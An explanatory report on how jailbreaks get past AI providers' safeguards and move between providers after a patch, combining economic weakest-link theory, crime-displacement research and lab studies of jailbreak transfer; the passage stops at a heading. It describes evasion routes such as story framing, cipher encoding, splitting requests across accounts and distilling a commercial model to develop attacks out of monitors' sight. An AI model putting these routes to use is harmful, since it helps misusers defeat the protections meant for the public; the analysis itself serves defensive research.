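# How attacks move between AI providers after one of them patches, and what could limit it

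## How providers guard their models, and what a patch changes

An AI provider is a company that offers a model to users through an app or a programming interface. Providers use safeguards, which are technical measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, for instance with weapons or hacking. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past these safeguards, and a patch is a change a provider makes to stop a jailbreak it knows about. Several companies now sell models of similar ability, but each can patch only its own, so a jailbreak that fails at one company may still work at another.

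Suppose a man asks one company's model to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The model refuses. On a forum he finds a way to disguise the request as part of a story, and the model then writes the program. Some days later the provider notices and retrains the filter that screens incoming messages, and the trick stops working. He may then try the same text on a rival's model. Whether it works there depends on the rival's defences and on what the two models have in common.

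### The layers of defence

Part of the protection is in the model itself. During training, developers show the model examples of requests it should decline and reward it for declining them. This refusal training changes how the model responds to a dangerous question but mostly leaves the knowledge needed to answer it in place. Users can therefore sometimes get an answer by rephrasing the request, splitting it into harmless-looking steps or setting it in another context, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, but much of biology and computer security is useful to defenders as well as attackers, and a model without that knowledge would be of little use to either.

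Providers guard their models with classifiers, which are separate models that read the user's message, the answer or both, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. A classifier can cut an answer off while the model is still writing it. Some developers instruct an ordinary language model to act as the classifier, which is quick to set up. Others train a dedicated one, which takes longer to build but is cheaper to run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that its first classifiers of this kind cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. However, a user can still evade classifiers by spreading a task over several innocent-looking questions or several accounts.

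Other monitors examine how the model produces its answer. As a model processes a request, it produces activations, lists of numbers that represent its intermediate calculations. A simple classifier, called a probe, can learn which patterns in them accompany harmful content. Probes add little cost or delay. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a provider can have a monitor read that text even if the user never sees it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of safeguards by the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends both kinds of monitoring because a user can get past a text filter by asking for the answer in code or in translation, but the reasoning behind the answer may still reveal that it is harmful.

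The last layer deals with accounts. After a conversation ends, larger and slower classifiers can search the records for signs of a jailbreak, staff can review what they flag, and the provider can close the account. This most affects people who develop new jailbreaks, because their failed attempts stay in the records. In the summer of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI switched off account bans so that the testers could work. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), towards the end the testers set off so many warnings while developing an attack that an ordinary user would probably have been banned. However, a ban doesn't stop the technique from working, and it doesn't by itself apply at other companies.

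All this describes hosted models, which run on computers the provider controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it privately, so its maker cannot filter or watch what users do with it, close their accounts, or patch the copies already released.

### Measuring a jailbreak

Researchers score a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers usefully when the jailbreak is used. Timm and colleagues use 72 requests for each field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks, in the final round of their test. A jailbreak that drew useful answers to 60 of the 72 would have an attack success rate of 83%.

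In that test, an answer counts as useful only if three automatic graders agree: it must comply with the request, keep to the subject, and contain at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. When the researchers compared the graders with human judgement on 600 responses, the graders had missed nearly a quarter of the real successes and counted about 2% of the failures as successes. The measured rate for a jailbreak that works often is therefore likely to be too low.

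A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a field, but the threshold for "most" varies between tests. Timm and colleagues set it at 75%, or 54 of the 72 requests. By that standard, the first jailbreak above is universal and the second is not, although the second still yields 18 dangerous answers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) uses a lower threshold but a stricter standard for the answers. A "highly effective" universal jailbreak must extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive information for the majority of questions in a field.

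Getting a model to answer one harmful question is far easier than getting it to answer a whole series. Anthropic ran a public contest with an earlier set of classifiers, which it never deployed, and asked participants to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight, taking about 50 hours each on average. The difference matters because Anthropic expects an amateur trying to build such a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company concedes that a short exchange might sometimes be enough, in which case a narrow jailbreak would be more dangerous than this reasoning implies.

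Neither measure captures capability gain, Anthropic's term for how much more an attacker can do with a jailbreak than with the tools already available. A jailbreak can score 83% and still provide only what a search engine would.

### What a patch covers, and how long it takes

Providers can change some layers much faster than others. They can close an account as soon as they decide to, retrain a probe quickly, and make a classifier stricter by lowering the score at which it blocks. Anthropic's 2025 report gives one to ten days for many classifier fixes, and weeks to months when an attack exposes a fundamental weakness that needs a new kind of defence. Refusal training is harder to adjust quickly because it changes the model's own parameters, which can affect everything else the model does.

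OpenAI describes a similar pattern in its work with government testers. It fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, but these were largely conventional software flaws, which engineers know how to fix. The biological safeguards took a summer of testing and repair, with meetings about once a week and more than a dozen detailed reports. Some repairs changed the classifiers, while others changed the product's configuration or how its rules were enforced.

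These times are counted from when the provider learns of the jailbreak, which may be well after people start using it. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for other jailbreaks.

How much a patch achieves depends on the range of attacks it covers. Suppose a jailbreak puts a request into a simple code that the model can decode but the filter cannot. The provider could block that exact message, or more broadly, train the filter to detect any request in that code. It could also address the mismatch between what the model and the filter can decode, for example by monitoring the model's activations, so that switching to a new code helps the attacker much less.

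Blocking exact prompts does little against anyone willing to rewrite them. Timm and colleagues collected jailbreaks from papers, code repositories and forums. They assumed, but did not measure, that providers had already patched the popular wordings, so they adapted most of the jailbreaks before use by keeping the mechanism and building a new prompt around it. Someone on a forum can rewrite a jailbreak in the same way.

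A patch for a whole family of prompts can do much better, even when the provider has seen very few of them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave a defence one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote a thousand imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers trained an input classifier on these and on harmless messages. Across three target models, the attack success rate for the strategies in their known form fell by 99.6% on average, so about one in 250 previously successful attacks still worked. For variants absent from the training data, such as a different code or an added instruction, it fell by 93.6%, so about one in 16 still worked.

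Simple pattern-matching, which looks for tell-tale strings of characters, did nearly as well as the trained classifier on known forms, but its performance dropped much more on the variants. The researchers chose those variants themselves, and an attacker can try many more in an evening.

Broad patches also block legitimate users, and providers want paying users to get answers, so they tend to favor narrower patches. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a classifier that blocks the specific technique Amazon reported in over 99% of cases, a figure that doesn't cover variants. The new classifier also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often than the old one did. Anthropic had also launched the model with a classifier that blocked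 almost all questions about biology. It later spent several weeks rewriting that classifier's rules and retraining it, which reduced biology-related interruptions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Some jailbreaks can't be fixed quickly, whether with a narrow patch or a broad one. Anthropic's draft scheme for grading jailbreaks allows a higher grade for those that exploit a fundamental capability of the model, which may take a provider a long time to patch.

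### Transfer and migration

If the man with the ransomware request takes his text to a second company and it works on that company's model, the technique has transferred. Migration means people like him moving to another provider after a refusal or a ban, and whether they actually do so is a separate question about their behavior.

Suppose a jailbreak gets the first model to answer 60 of 72 requests before the patch and 9 of 72 after it. If the same text gets the rival's model to answer 57 of the 72, an attack success rate of 79%, the jailbreak has transferred. A researcher with an account at each company can test this, but the result doesn't show what misusers do.

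An attacker and a technique can move between providers separately. A banned user may switch to a model with safeguards so weak that it answers the plain question, or may write a new jailbreak for the new model. A technique may also work on every model while the person using it gives up, or stays with the same provider and rewords the prompt to get around the patch. A narrow patch makes rewording easier.

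Timm and colleagues found large differences between companies' safeguards and concluded that terrorists, when one model stops them, "could potentially shop around" for another. Their experiment tested prompts on models and did not observe attackers, so it supports the claim that someone who looked for a less guarded model would find one, but it doesn't show whether attackers do look. Evidence that attackers used several models, in turn, doesn't show that a jailbreak carried over between them. If investigators find that a criminal group used three chatbots, the group may have moved from one to the next because it was blocked, or it may simply have preferred to use all three.

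Evidence of migration is also much harder to collect than evidence of transfer. Researchers can test transfer by running the same attack on two models, ideally before and after the patch. To test migration, they need records that follow one person from company to company, and a provider ordinarily sees only its own accounts. To show that a patch caused the move, an investigator would have to know that the person relied on the blocked technique and left only after losing it.

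## Economic theory and crime research on attackers who can choose their target

If misusers can take their requests to any provider, the public's protection depends on the model with the weakest safeguards among those that can help them. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. They have studied it in city walls, airlines and computer networks, mostly to find out how it changes each member's incentive to spend money on security.

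### The weakest-link rule

A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who paid nothing towards it. Economists traditionally assumed that its supply is the sum of what the members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described other rules that matter in practice. Under the weakest-link rule, the supply equals the smallest contribution:

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

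Here X is the amount everyone gets, and x₁ to xₙ are the members' contributions. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), Varian illustrates the rules with a city's defences. If the wall varies in height and the enemy can climb it anywhere, the city is only as safe as the wall's lowest stretch. Companies that sell equally capable models are like neighbours who each maintain a stretch of that wall.

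Varian then works out how much effort each member will choose. Member i receives the payoff

P(F) · vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the member's effort, cᵢ is the cost of each unit of effort, vᵢ is what the member gains if the system holds, and P(F) is the probability that it holds. Under the weakest-link rule, F is the smallest effort anyone makes, so raising your own stretch above the lowest one costs money and gains nothing. Suppose one neighbour, acting alone, would build high enough to keep the enemy out 95% of the time. Another has less to lose, or pays more for stone, and would stop at 75%. The careful neighbour will then stop at 75% too. The member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how safe everyone is.

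Effort can also settle lower than that. If each neighbour expects the others to build only to 50%, each builds to 50%, and none gains by changing its own level alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. The weakest-link rule allows a range of these equilibria, from no effort up to the level that the least willing member would choose.

When efforts add up, by contrast, the member with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the rest free-ride. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the different rules in laboratory games where players moved in turn. As the theory predicts, players free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

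Adding members makes a weakest-link system less reliable if their costs differ, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom security is expensive. If the members are identical, Varian finds that their number makes no difference and that they choose the level of effort that is best for the group. But that level is best overall only if the members bear all the losses themselves. Most of the damage from a ransomware attack falls on its victims, not on the company whose model helped write the program, so a level of security that suits every provider may still be too low for the public.

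The theory also predicts that careful providers will weaken their safeguards to the level of careless ones, but this hasn't happened. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking the leading models varied more than a hundredfold. The best-guarded providers presumably benefit from their safeguards whatever their rivals do, for example by staying out of the news when police trace an attack to a chatbot.

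Varian also considers legal liability. Strict liability, which makes members pay whenever the system fails, doesn't generally produce the right effort in a weakest-link system. A negligence rule can produce it. Under that rule, a court sets a level of due care, and a member pays for the others' losses only if it fell short of that level. The standard also gives members a common level to aim for when many equilibria are possible.

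### Interdependent security

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, asked a related question about airlines. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but airlines rarely screen bags that arrive on another carrier's flight, so a rival's carelessness can still bring down its plane. Let p be the probability of a loss from the airline's own bags if it doesn't screen them, q the probability of a loss from a careless rival's bags, L the size of the loss and c the cost of screening. If the rival screens, screening pays when

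c < pL

If the rival doesn't screen, it pays only when

c < pL(1 − q)

The threshold is lower in this case because screening no longer protects an airline completely. In the paper's example, p is 20%, q is 10%, L is 1,000 and c is 185, which gives each airline the following expected costs.

| | Rival screens | Rival doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| Airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| Airline doesn't screen | 200 | 280 |

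An airline saves 15 by screening if its rival also screens, but loses 5 if its rival doesn't. So either both screen or neither does, and if neither does, each pays 280 instead of 185. A credible assurance that the other will screen is enough to get each airline to start screening.

If screening cost 240, an assurance wouldn't be enough. Each airline would do better not to screen, whatever its rival did, although both would be better off if both screened. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and getting out of it takes a fine, a subsidy or an enforced rule.

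The number of members matters much more in some settings than in others. A bomb destroys only one plane, so with ten airlines the lower threshold is still about 181. But a virus can spread from one unprotected computer to all the others. With the same values of p, q and L, an owner whose neighbours are all unprotected would pay up to 180 for security on a network of two computers, but only about 77 on a network of ten. That amount approaches zero as the network grows.

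A jailbreak resembles a virus in that using it once doesn't use it up. But a misuser who succeeds at one provider doesn't directly damage another, so a provider that guards its own model gets much of the benefit. Burglary, which Kunreuther and Heal also discuss, is a closer comparison. If a burglar picks one of five identical houses at random, each has a 20% chance of a break-in. If one owner puts up a visible alarm and the burglar avoids that house, the risk to each of the other four rises to 25%. The higher risk gives their owners more reason to buy alarms too.

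Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, extend the airline theory to terrorists who look for the airline with the weakest security. Their example is the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103, in which terrorists put the bomb on a flight from Malta and it reached the Pan Am plane as transferred baggage. Heal and Kunreuther conclude that an airline is more likely to invest in security when attackers respond to security in this way than when its risk is fixed.

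They also show how one airline's investment in screening can lead the others to invest. In their example, screening costs two airlines 85 each. While a third, riskier airline doesn't screen, screening is worth at most 75 to each of the two, so they don't invest. Once the third airline starts screening, it becomes worth at least 90 to each of them, so they invest too.

How well this would work among AI providers depends on how much they lose when their safeguards fail. A burgled household loses its own property, but a provider whose model helps a criminal may lose customers or a lawsuit, or may lose nothing if nobody finds out which model the criminal used.

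### What the attacker pays

A simple formula can describe the attacker's choice between providers:

net gain from provider i = Vᵢ − Bᵢ − Sᵢ − Rᵢ

An attacker's net gain from using a provider's model is V − B − S − R. V is the value of the model's help, compared with what the attacker could do without it. B is the time and money needed to find a jailbreak that works on the model. S is the time and money needed to switch to that provider, which includes opening an account and learning how its model behaves. R is the risk of detection, meaning the probability of getting caught multiplied by the attacker's loss if caught. The attacker goes to the provider with the largest net gain, and gives up if no provider offers a net gain above zero.

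Suppose all the models are equally useful, and switching models and being detected cost the attacker nothing. Then only B matters. Timm and colleagues published estimates of it for four models in July 2026. An attacker with FAR.AI's software would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they are 95% confident that finding one, if it exists, would cost more than $14,200. The attacker's lowest cost then depends on which provider improves its safeguards.

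| Models with improved safeguards | Attacker's lowest price |
|---|---|
| None | $58 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $58 |
| Grok 4.5 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to the level of the other two | More than $14,200 |

Further work on the two strongest models does not change the price of an attack. Fixing Grok alone raises the price almost fivefold, to $278, but better safeguards on Grok cannot raise it further because attackers can then switch to Gemini. Most of the benefit of fixing Grok comes only when Google also fixes Gemini.

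The price increase from $58 to $278 stops anyone who values the help at, say, $150, but is unlikely to stop someone planning a ransomware campaign. An open-weight model good enough for the task would also keep the price down, whatever the other companies did.

The two low prices are for a jailbreak that works in at least one of five fields, but an attacker usually has a particular field in mind. The estimates for chemical weapons are $102 for Grok and $307 for Gemini, and those for cyberattacks are $206 for Grok and $581 for Gemini. In biology, the researchers found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, so they could not identify a weakest link.

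### When providers share weaknesses

An attacker gains more by switching providers if the providers have different weaknesses. Suppose a hundred jailbreaks circulate on a forum, and each of four providers is vulnerable to ten of them. An attacker picks a jailbreak at random and tries it on all four. If the same ten work everywhere, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time, and trying a second provider doesn't help.

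If the failures are instead independent, a jailbreak that works on one model is no more likely than any other to work on the next. The chance that all four models resist a given jailbreak is then 0.9⁴, or 66%, so an attacker who tries it on all four succeeds 34% of the time. An attacker who tries five jailbreaks on every model succeeds roughly 40% of the time if the weaknesses coincide and almost 90% of the time if they are independent.

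Shared weaknesses also change the effect of a patch. Suppose one provider blocks all ten jailbreaks that work on its model, and an attacker again tries one jailbreak on all four providers' models.

| | Same weaknesses | Independent weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 10% | 34% |
| One provider patches its own model | 10% | 27% |
| It tells the others, and they block the same ten | 0% | 24% |

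If the weaknesses coincide, an unshared patch does nothing against an attacker who switches providers, while sharing it stops the attacker everywhere. If the weaknesses are independent, the provider's own patch helps somewhat, but sharing it adds little because only about one of the ten jailbreaks would have worked at any given rival. Sharing therefore helps most when jailbreaks transfer well. Real models lie somewhere between the two columns, and attackers adapt their jailbreaks after a patch, so the 0% is a best case.

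### Better models, discouraged attackers and detection

All these calculations treat the models as equally capable. If one is much better at the task, an attacker may be willing to pay more to break it. Suppose a strong, well-guarded model's help is worth $20,000 to an attacker, and a jailbreak for it costs $15,000. A weaker model's help is worth $1,000, and a jailbreak for it costs $58. The attacker would gain $5,000 from the strong model and $942 from the weak one, so they would pick the strong one.

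If the strongest model's provider raises the cost of a jailbreak to $20,000, the attacker switches to a weaker model and gets much less useful help. Hardening the strongest model therefore helps unless something equally useful is available elsewhere. It helps most soon after a release, when one provider's model can do things that no other model can.

Attackers may also give up, although FAR.AI's announcement of its test results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), argues that an attacker whom one model refuses is "unlikely to give up and walk away". It describes a race in which the attacker either finds a vulnerable model, settles for something less severe or attracts the attention of security staff. It has no data on how often each outcome occurs. In the example with independent weaknesses, an attacker who tries the four providers one after another has a 34% overall chance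 of success if they never quit, but only 17% if they have a 50% chance of quitting after each failure.

Varian also models a contest in which a defender and an attacker each choose how much effort to make. If the defender has the lower ratio of costs to potential gain, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make its greatest possible effort and the attacker still keeps trying. A modest rise in the price of a jailbreak is therefore more likely to discourage a casual misuser than a criminal group expecting a large payout.

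Detection could matter more than any of the published prices, which cover only running prompts through the models. Suppose an attacker sees a 2% chance that a provider will report them to the police, and would pay $50,000 to avoid that. The risk adds $1,000 to the cost of using that provider, several times the price difference between Grok and Gemini. An attacker who knew which companies watched their accounts closely would choose mainly on that basis. A ban alone adds much less to the cost. Detection at one provider stops the attacker from moving only if it leads to an arrest, or to a warning that the next provider acts on.

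It also matters whether attackers can see a safeguard. Kunreuther and Heal contrast visible burglar alarms with LoJack, a hidden device for tracking stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so they can't avoid it by picking a different car. Kunreuther and Heal cite an estimate by the economists Ayres and Levitt that in high-crime areas one more LoJack has a social benefit of up to 15 times its cost, although owners who install one receive less than a tenth of the total benefit.

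A refusal is more like the visible alarm, because the user learns at once that this model won't help. Monitoring that users can't see is closer to LoJack. Such monitoring may make people who misuse models more cautious at every provider, but the company that pays for it would then get only part of the benefit.

### What crime does when one target gets harder

Criminologists have evidence on how often offenders actually switch targets. They call it displacement when protecting one target shifts crime to another, and diffusion of benefits when crime also falls at targets the measure didn't cover. Much of this research concerns situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks, lighting or cameras. These make crimes harder or riskier to commit without trying to change the offender's motives, and safeguards on AI models work in much the same way.

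Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, which contained 574 observations. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. In 13 of the studies they could compare the amounts, and where crime moved to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction at the protected target.

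The percentages are rough. Two reviewers judged whether each observation was consistent with displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which hosts the evaluations online, recommends using the results only as a general guide. Each evaluation supplied between five and six observations on average, so there is less independent evidence than the total of 574 suggests. Still, later reviews support the same general conclusion, including *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), which covers police operations concentrated in particular places.

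A common explanation for the spillover benefits is that offenders don't know exactly where a measure applies, and some overestimate its reach. Similarly, if one chatbot refuses a request, the person who made it may assume that the others will refuse too.

If AI misusers behaved like the offenders in these studies, the price calculation would be too pessimistic. For example, if a patch stopped 100 misusers at one provider and 30 of them then succeeded at another, the patch would still have prevented 70 cases of misuse, even though a weaker model was available all along.

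Moving between AI providers is probably easier than moving between neighbourhoods, because opening an account with another chatbot can take a few minutes, while an offender who changes neighbourhoods has to travel and get to know an unfamiliar area. Most of the crime research is about this movement from place to place. Switching chatbots is more like choosing a different target or method, and researchers know far less about those kinds of displacement, according to *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a summary by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. CREST considers this an important gap for crimes such as terrorism, where the choice of target and tactics matters a great deal. It also warns that many of the studies are quasi-experimental, which makes it hard to tell whether the prevention measure caused the change.

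Researchers also usually count crimes in the surrounding area and don't follow individual offenders, so they can miss those who move further away. Determined attackers may also behave differently from the average offender. Heal and Kunreuther base their theory of target choice partly on research showing that terrorists shift to less protected targets. A curious teenager may lose interest after one chatbot refuses, but a ransomware group has good reason to try the next model because it depends on the income. Averages taken largely from everyday crimes such as theft and burglary are better evidence about the teenager than about the group.

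## Laboratory experiments on why jailbreaks transfer between models

After one company patches a jailbreak, an attacker can use it at another company only if the two models share the weakness behind it. Researchers study this by developing attacks on one model, the source, and trying the same text on another, the target. Most researchers use open-weight models, which let them examine a model's internal calculations as well as its answers.

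### Early transferable attacks

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used a program to generate jailbreaks, which people had until then mostly written by hand. The program added a string of text to a harmful request and repeatedly altered the string, using an open-weight model's parameters to find changes that made the model more likely to comply. These strings, called adversarial suffixes, look mostly like nonsense to people.

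The researchers computed suffixes on two families of open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, using 25 harmful requests. They then tried the suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests.

| Target | Request alone | Best single suffix from Vicuna | At least one of several suffixes works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |
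| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

The success figures for PaLM 2, a Google model, are somewhat inflated because the researchers checked eight answers to each request and counted the attack as successful if any one of them was a success.

Zou and colleagues suspected that the suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on answers from ChatGPT. They proposed training other models on answers from Claude and GPT-4 to see whether attacks on those two models would improve too. They also found that suffixes transferred less well when the search ran for too long, because it fitted them too closely to the source model.

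These suffixes mostly fail on current models, according to Angell (2026), a researcher at New York University. But attackers can reword text that fails, so transfer rates for unchanged text understate what a persistent attacker can do. One of the 2023 researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and got the model to answer nearly all of them.

Transfer is also related to the request itself. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* identifies three statistical properties that correlate with successful transfer, one of which concerns how the model responds internally to the request without a suffix.

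### Similarity between models

If Vicuna's resemblance to GPT-3.5 explains the high transfer rate, jailbreaks should generally transfer better between similar models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) tested this on 20 open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. Their paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, first appeared in 2025 as *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*.

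The researchers applied 33 existing jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They drew ten answers to each prompt from every model, about two million answers in all. A grading model scored each answer from 0, for one that was safe or irrelevant, to 1, for one that fully helped with the harmful request. From the ten scores, s₁ to s₁₀, they calculated two measures:

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

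success = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀)

A prompt that gets one answer worth 0.9 and nine refusals has a strength of 0.09 but a success score of 0.9. The researchers counted a prompt as breaking the target if its success score was at least 0.5.

To measure how similar two models are, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt they recorded the model's activations, also called representations, about 80% of the way through its layers. They then linked each prompt to the 100 others with the closest representations, and compared the links in the two models:

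similarity = links found in both models / links found in at least one

If 60 of each prompt's 100 neighbours are the same in both models, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. The measure uses only which prompts lie close together, so it works for models of different sizes. The researchers chose harmless prompts so that a high score wouldn't simply mean that both models refuse the same things.

For each pair of models, they then calculated how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that broke the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. They averaged the values for the two directions of transfer.

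When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on the source model was never a poor predictor of transfer. Results varied widely among dissimilar models, and some of those pairs also showed strong transfer. The relationship was much tighter for models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives just 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of Llama. The researchers also chose the 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would with a depth chosen in advance.

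In the February talk, Angell called the overall correlation loose and said similarity might be a proxy for some other cause. An audience member pointed out that a model would have nearly the same representations before and after refusal training but refuse very different requests. Angell accepted that such counterexamples could exist. Two companies' models could likewise be very similar but differ in how easily a jailbreak works on them, because one company has done much more safety training.

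### Testing the cause with distillation

A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues tried to make models more similar. They used distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers. If similarity causes transfer, attacks developed on the student should work better on the teacher after distillation. Zou and colleagues had proposed a similar experiment.

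The researchers ran the experiment on three pairs of models, each with a student and a teacher from different families. They trained the student on the teacher's answers to 52,000 instructions, all harmless, and on examples of the student's own refusals, so that it would keep its safety training. The similarity between student and teacher rose in all three pairs. For example, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42 when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

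The first test used the same fixed set of 10,329 prompts. Prompts that were strong on the student had higher average success on the teacher after distillation than before, although the increase was small for the smaller models.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers changed neither the prompts nor the teacher, so each prompt worked exactly as well on the teacher as before. Distillation changed only which prompts counted as strong on the student, which made the student a better guide to what would work on the teacher. For example, a well-known jailbreak scored almost 0.9 on one of the Qwen models but did poorly on its Llama teacher, and after distillation the Qwen model largely resisted it too.

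A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers computed new suffixes on each student before and after distillation. The suffixes from the distilled students worked better on the teacher in all three pairs, so the attacks themselves had improved. According to Angell, the relative gain was almost 50% in one pair and larger for the biggest models. But distillation changes many things about a model, so the experiment doesn't prove that the representations were responsible.

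The experiment also suggests a way around account monitoring. An attacker could ask a commercial model only harmless questions, train an imitation on the answers, and develop the jailbreak on the imitation, where the provider would never see the failed attempts. Angell and colleagues showed this only by imitating open-weight models, which are much weaker than the leading commercial models and have no filters around them. They conclude that companies can't rely on training safeguards into the model and should add external classifiers.

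### Why personas transfer better than ciphers

In the published version of their study, Angell and colleagues report that persona-style jailbreaks transferred between models much more often than cipher-based ones. Persona-style jailbreaks use ordinary language to give the model a role or to present the request as legitimate. Cipher-based jailbreaks disguise the request by changing its letters or writing it in a code.

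Their explanation is that models learn similar representations of ordinary language, so a persuasive framing has a similar effect on many of them. Whether a cipher works depends more on the particular model, because models differ in what they can decode. In Angell's example, a model misread a disguised request for hacking software and explained an ordinary remote-access tool instead.

Persona jailbreaks don't work on every model either. Angell recalls that the one the Qwen model learned to resist was very effective on three to six of the 20 models and weak on the others.

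The gap between the two types may narrow as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. If all the leading models can read a cipher, a jailbreak that uses it will no longer fail to transfer because a rival's model can't decode it. Angell and colleagues tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters, so their result may overstate how badly ciphers transfer between today's leading models.

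Two other studies support the idea that shared representations matter. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery compared a model's activations under different types of jailbreak. They extracted a vector, a direction in the space of activations, from one type and used it to make other, quite different types less effective. This suggests that many jailbreaks act on the same internal mechanism, although the finding concerns different attacks on one model, not the transfer of an attack between models.

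*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) examines attacks that should not transfer if this account is right. These attacks broke language models by manipulating their internal representations directly, but failed on other models. Two models can give the same answers while arranging their internal calculations differently, so a change that works in one may not work in the other. Text attacks avoid this problem because every model receives the same words.

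Image jailbreaks have generally failed to transfer between models. Each model that accepts images uses its own component to convert them into its internal format. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* reports that image jailbreaks can transfer if the two models' internal representations are similar enough.

### From open-weight models to commercial ones

Studies from 2026 find that attacks still transfer from open-weight models to commercial ones, but at rates below the highest reported in 2023. In *JailBound* (2026), researchers developed attacks on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested them unchanged on other models. The attacks succeeded 41% of the time on a small Llama model and 44% on a small Gemma model. Success rates on commercial models were 36% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30% for GPT-4.1 and 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) also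 reports a 21% success rate in a preliminary test of transfer to commercial models.

Filters may explain some of the lower rates on commercial models, which don't necessarily share fewer weaknesses with open ones. Companies don't publish how their filters work, so when an attack fails, researchers often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the text first. Zou and colleagues had this problem with Claude in 2023, when a filter in its chat interface appeared to stop many requests before the model answered.

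The cause of the failure matters if the attacker is willing to rewrite the prompt. The new wording only has to get past the filter if the model itself would have complied, but it has to get past both if the model would also have refused. Experiments on open-weight models without filters can't distinguish these cases for a commercial product. Their transfer rates indicate how much the underlying models have in common, and could differ greatly from the rate between two finished products. None of these experiments measures an attack before and after a company patches against it.

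Transfer can also be easier in one direction than the other, which Angell and colleagues' averaging hides. *SoK* (2026), a systematic review of jailbreak research, tested prompts built on four source models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7, against three open-weight targets. The best attack method transferred about 43% of the time on average. Several methods worked better on the targets than on the source models. A jailbreak developed on a well-guarded model may therefore work even better on a poorly guarded one.

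Part of that effect may have little to do with the jailbreak, because a model with weak refusal training might have answered the request without it. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), which uses transfer to small models as a warning signal, a jailbreak for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters also got an unsafe answer from OPT-125m, which is over 500 times smaller and has no refusal training. Readers can check for this in Zou and colleagues' results, where the request-alone column gives the success rate without any jailbreak.

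### Attackers and targets of different ability

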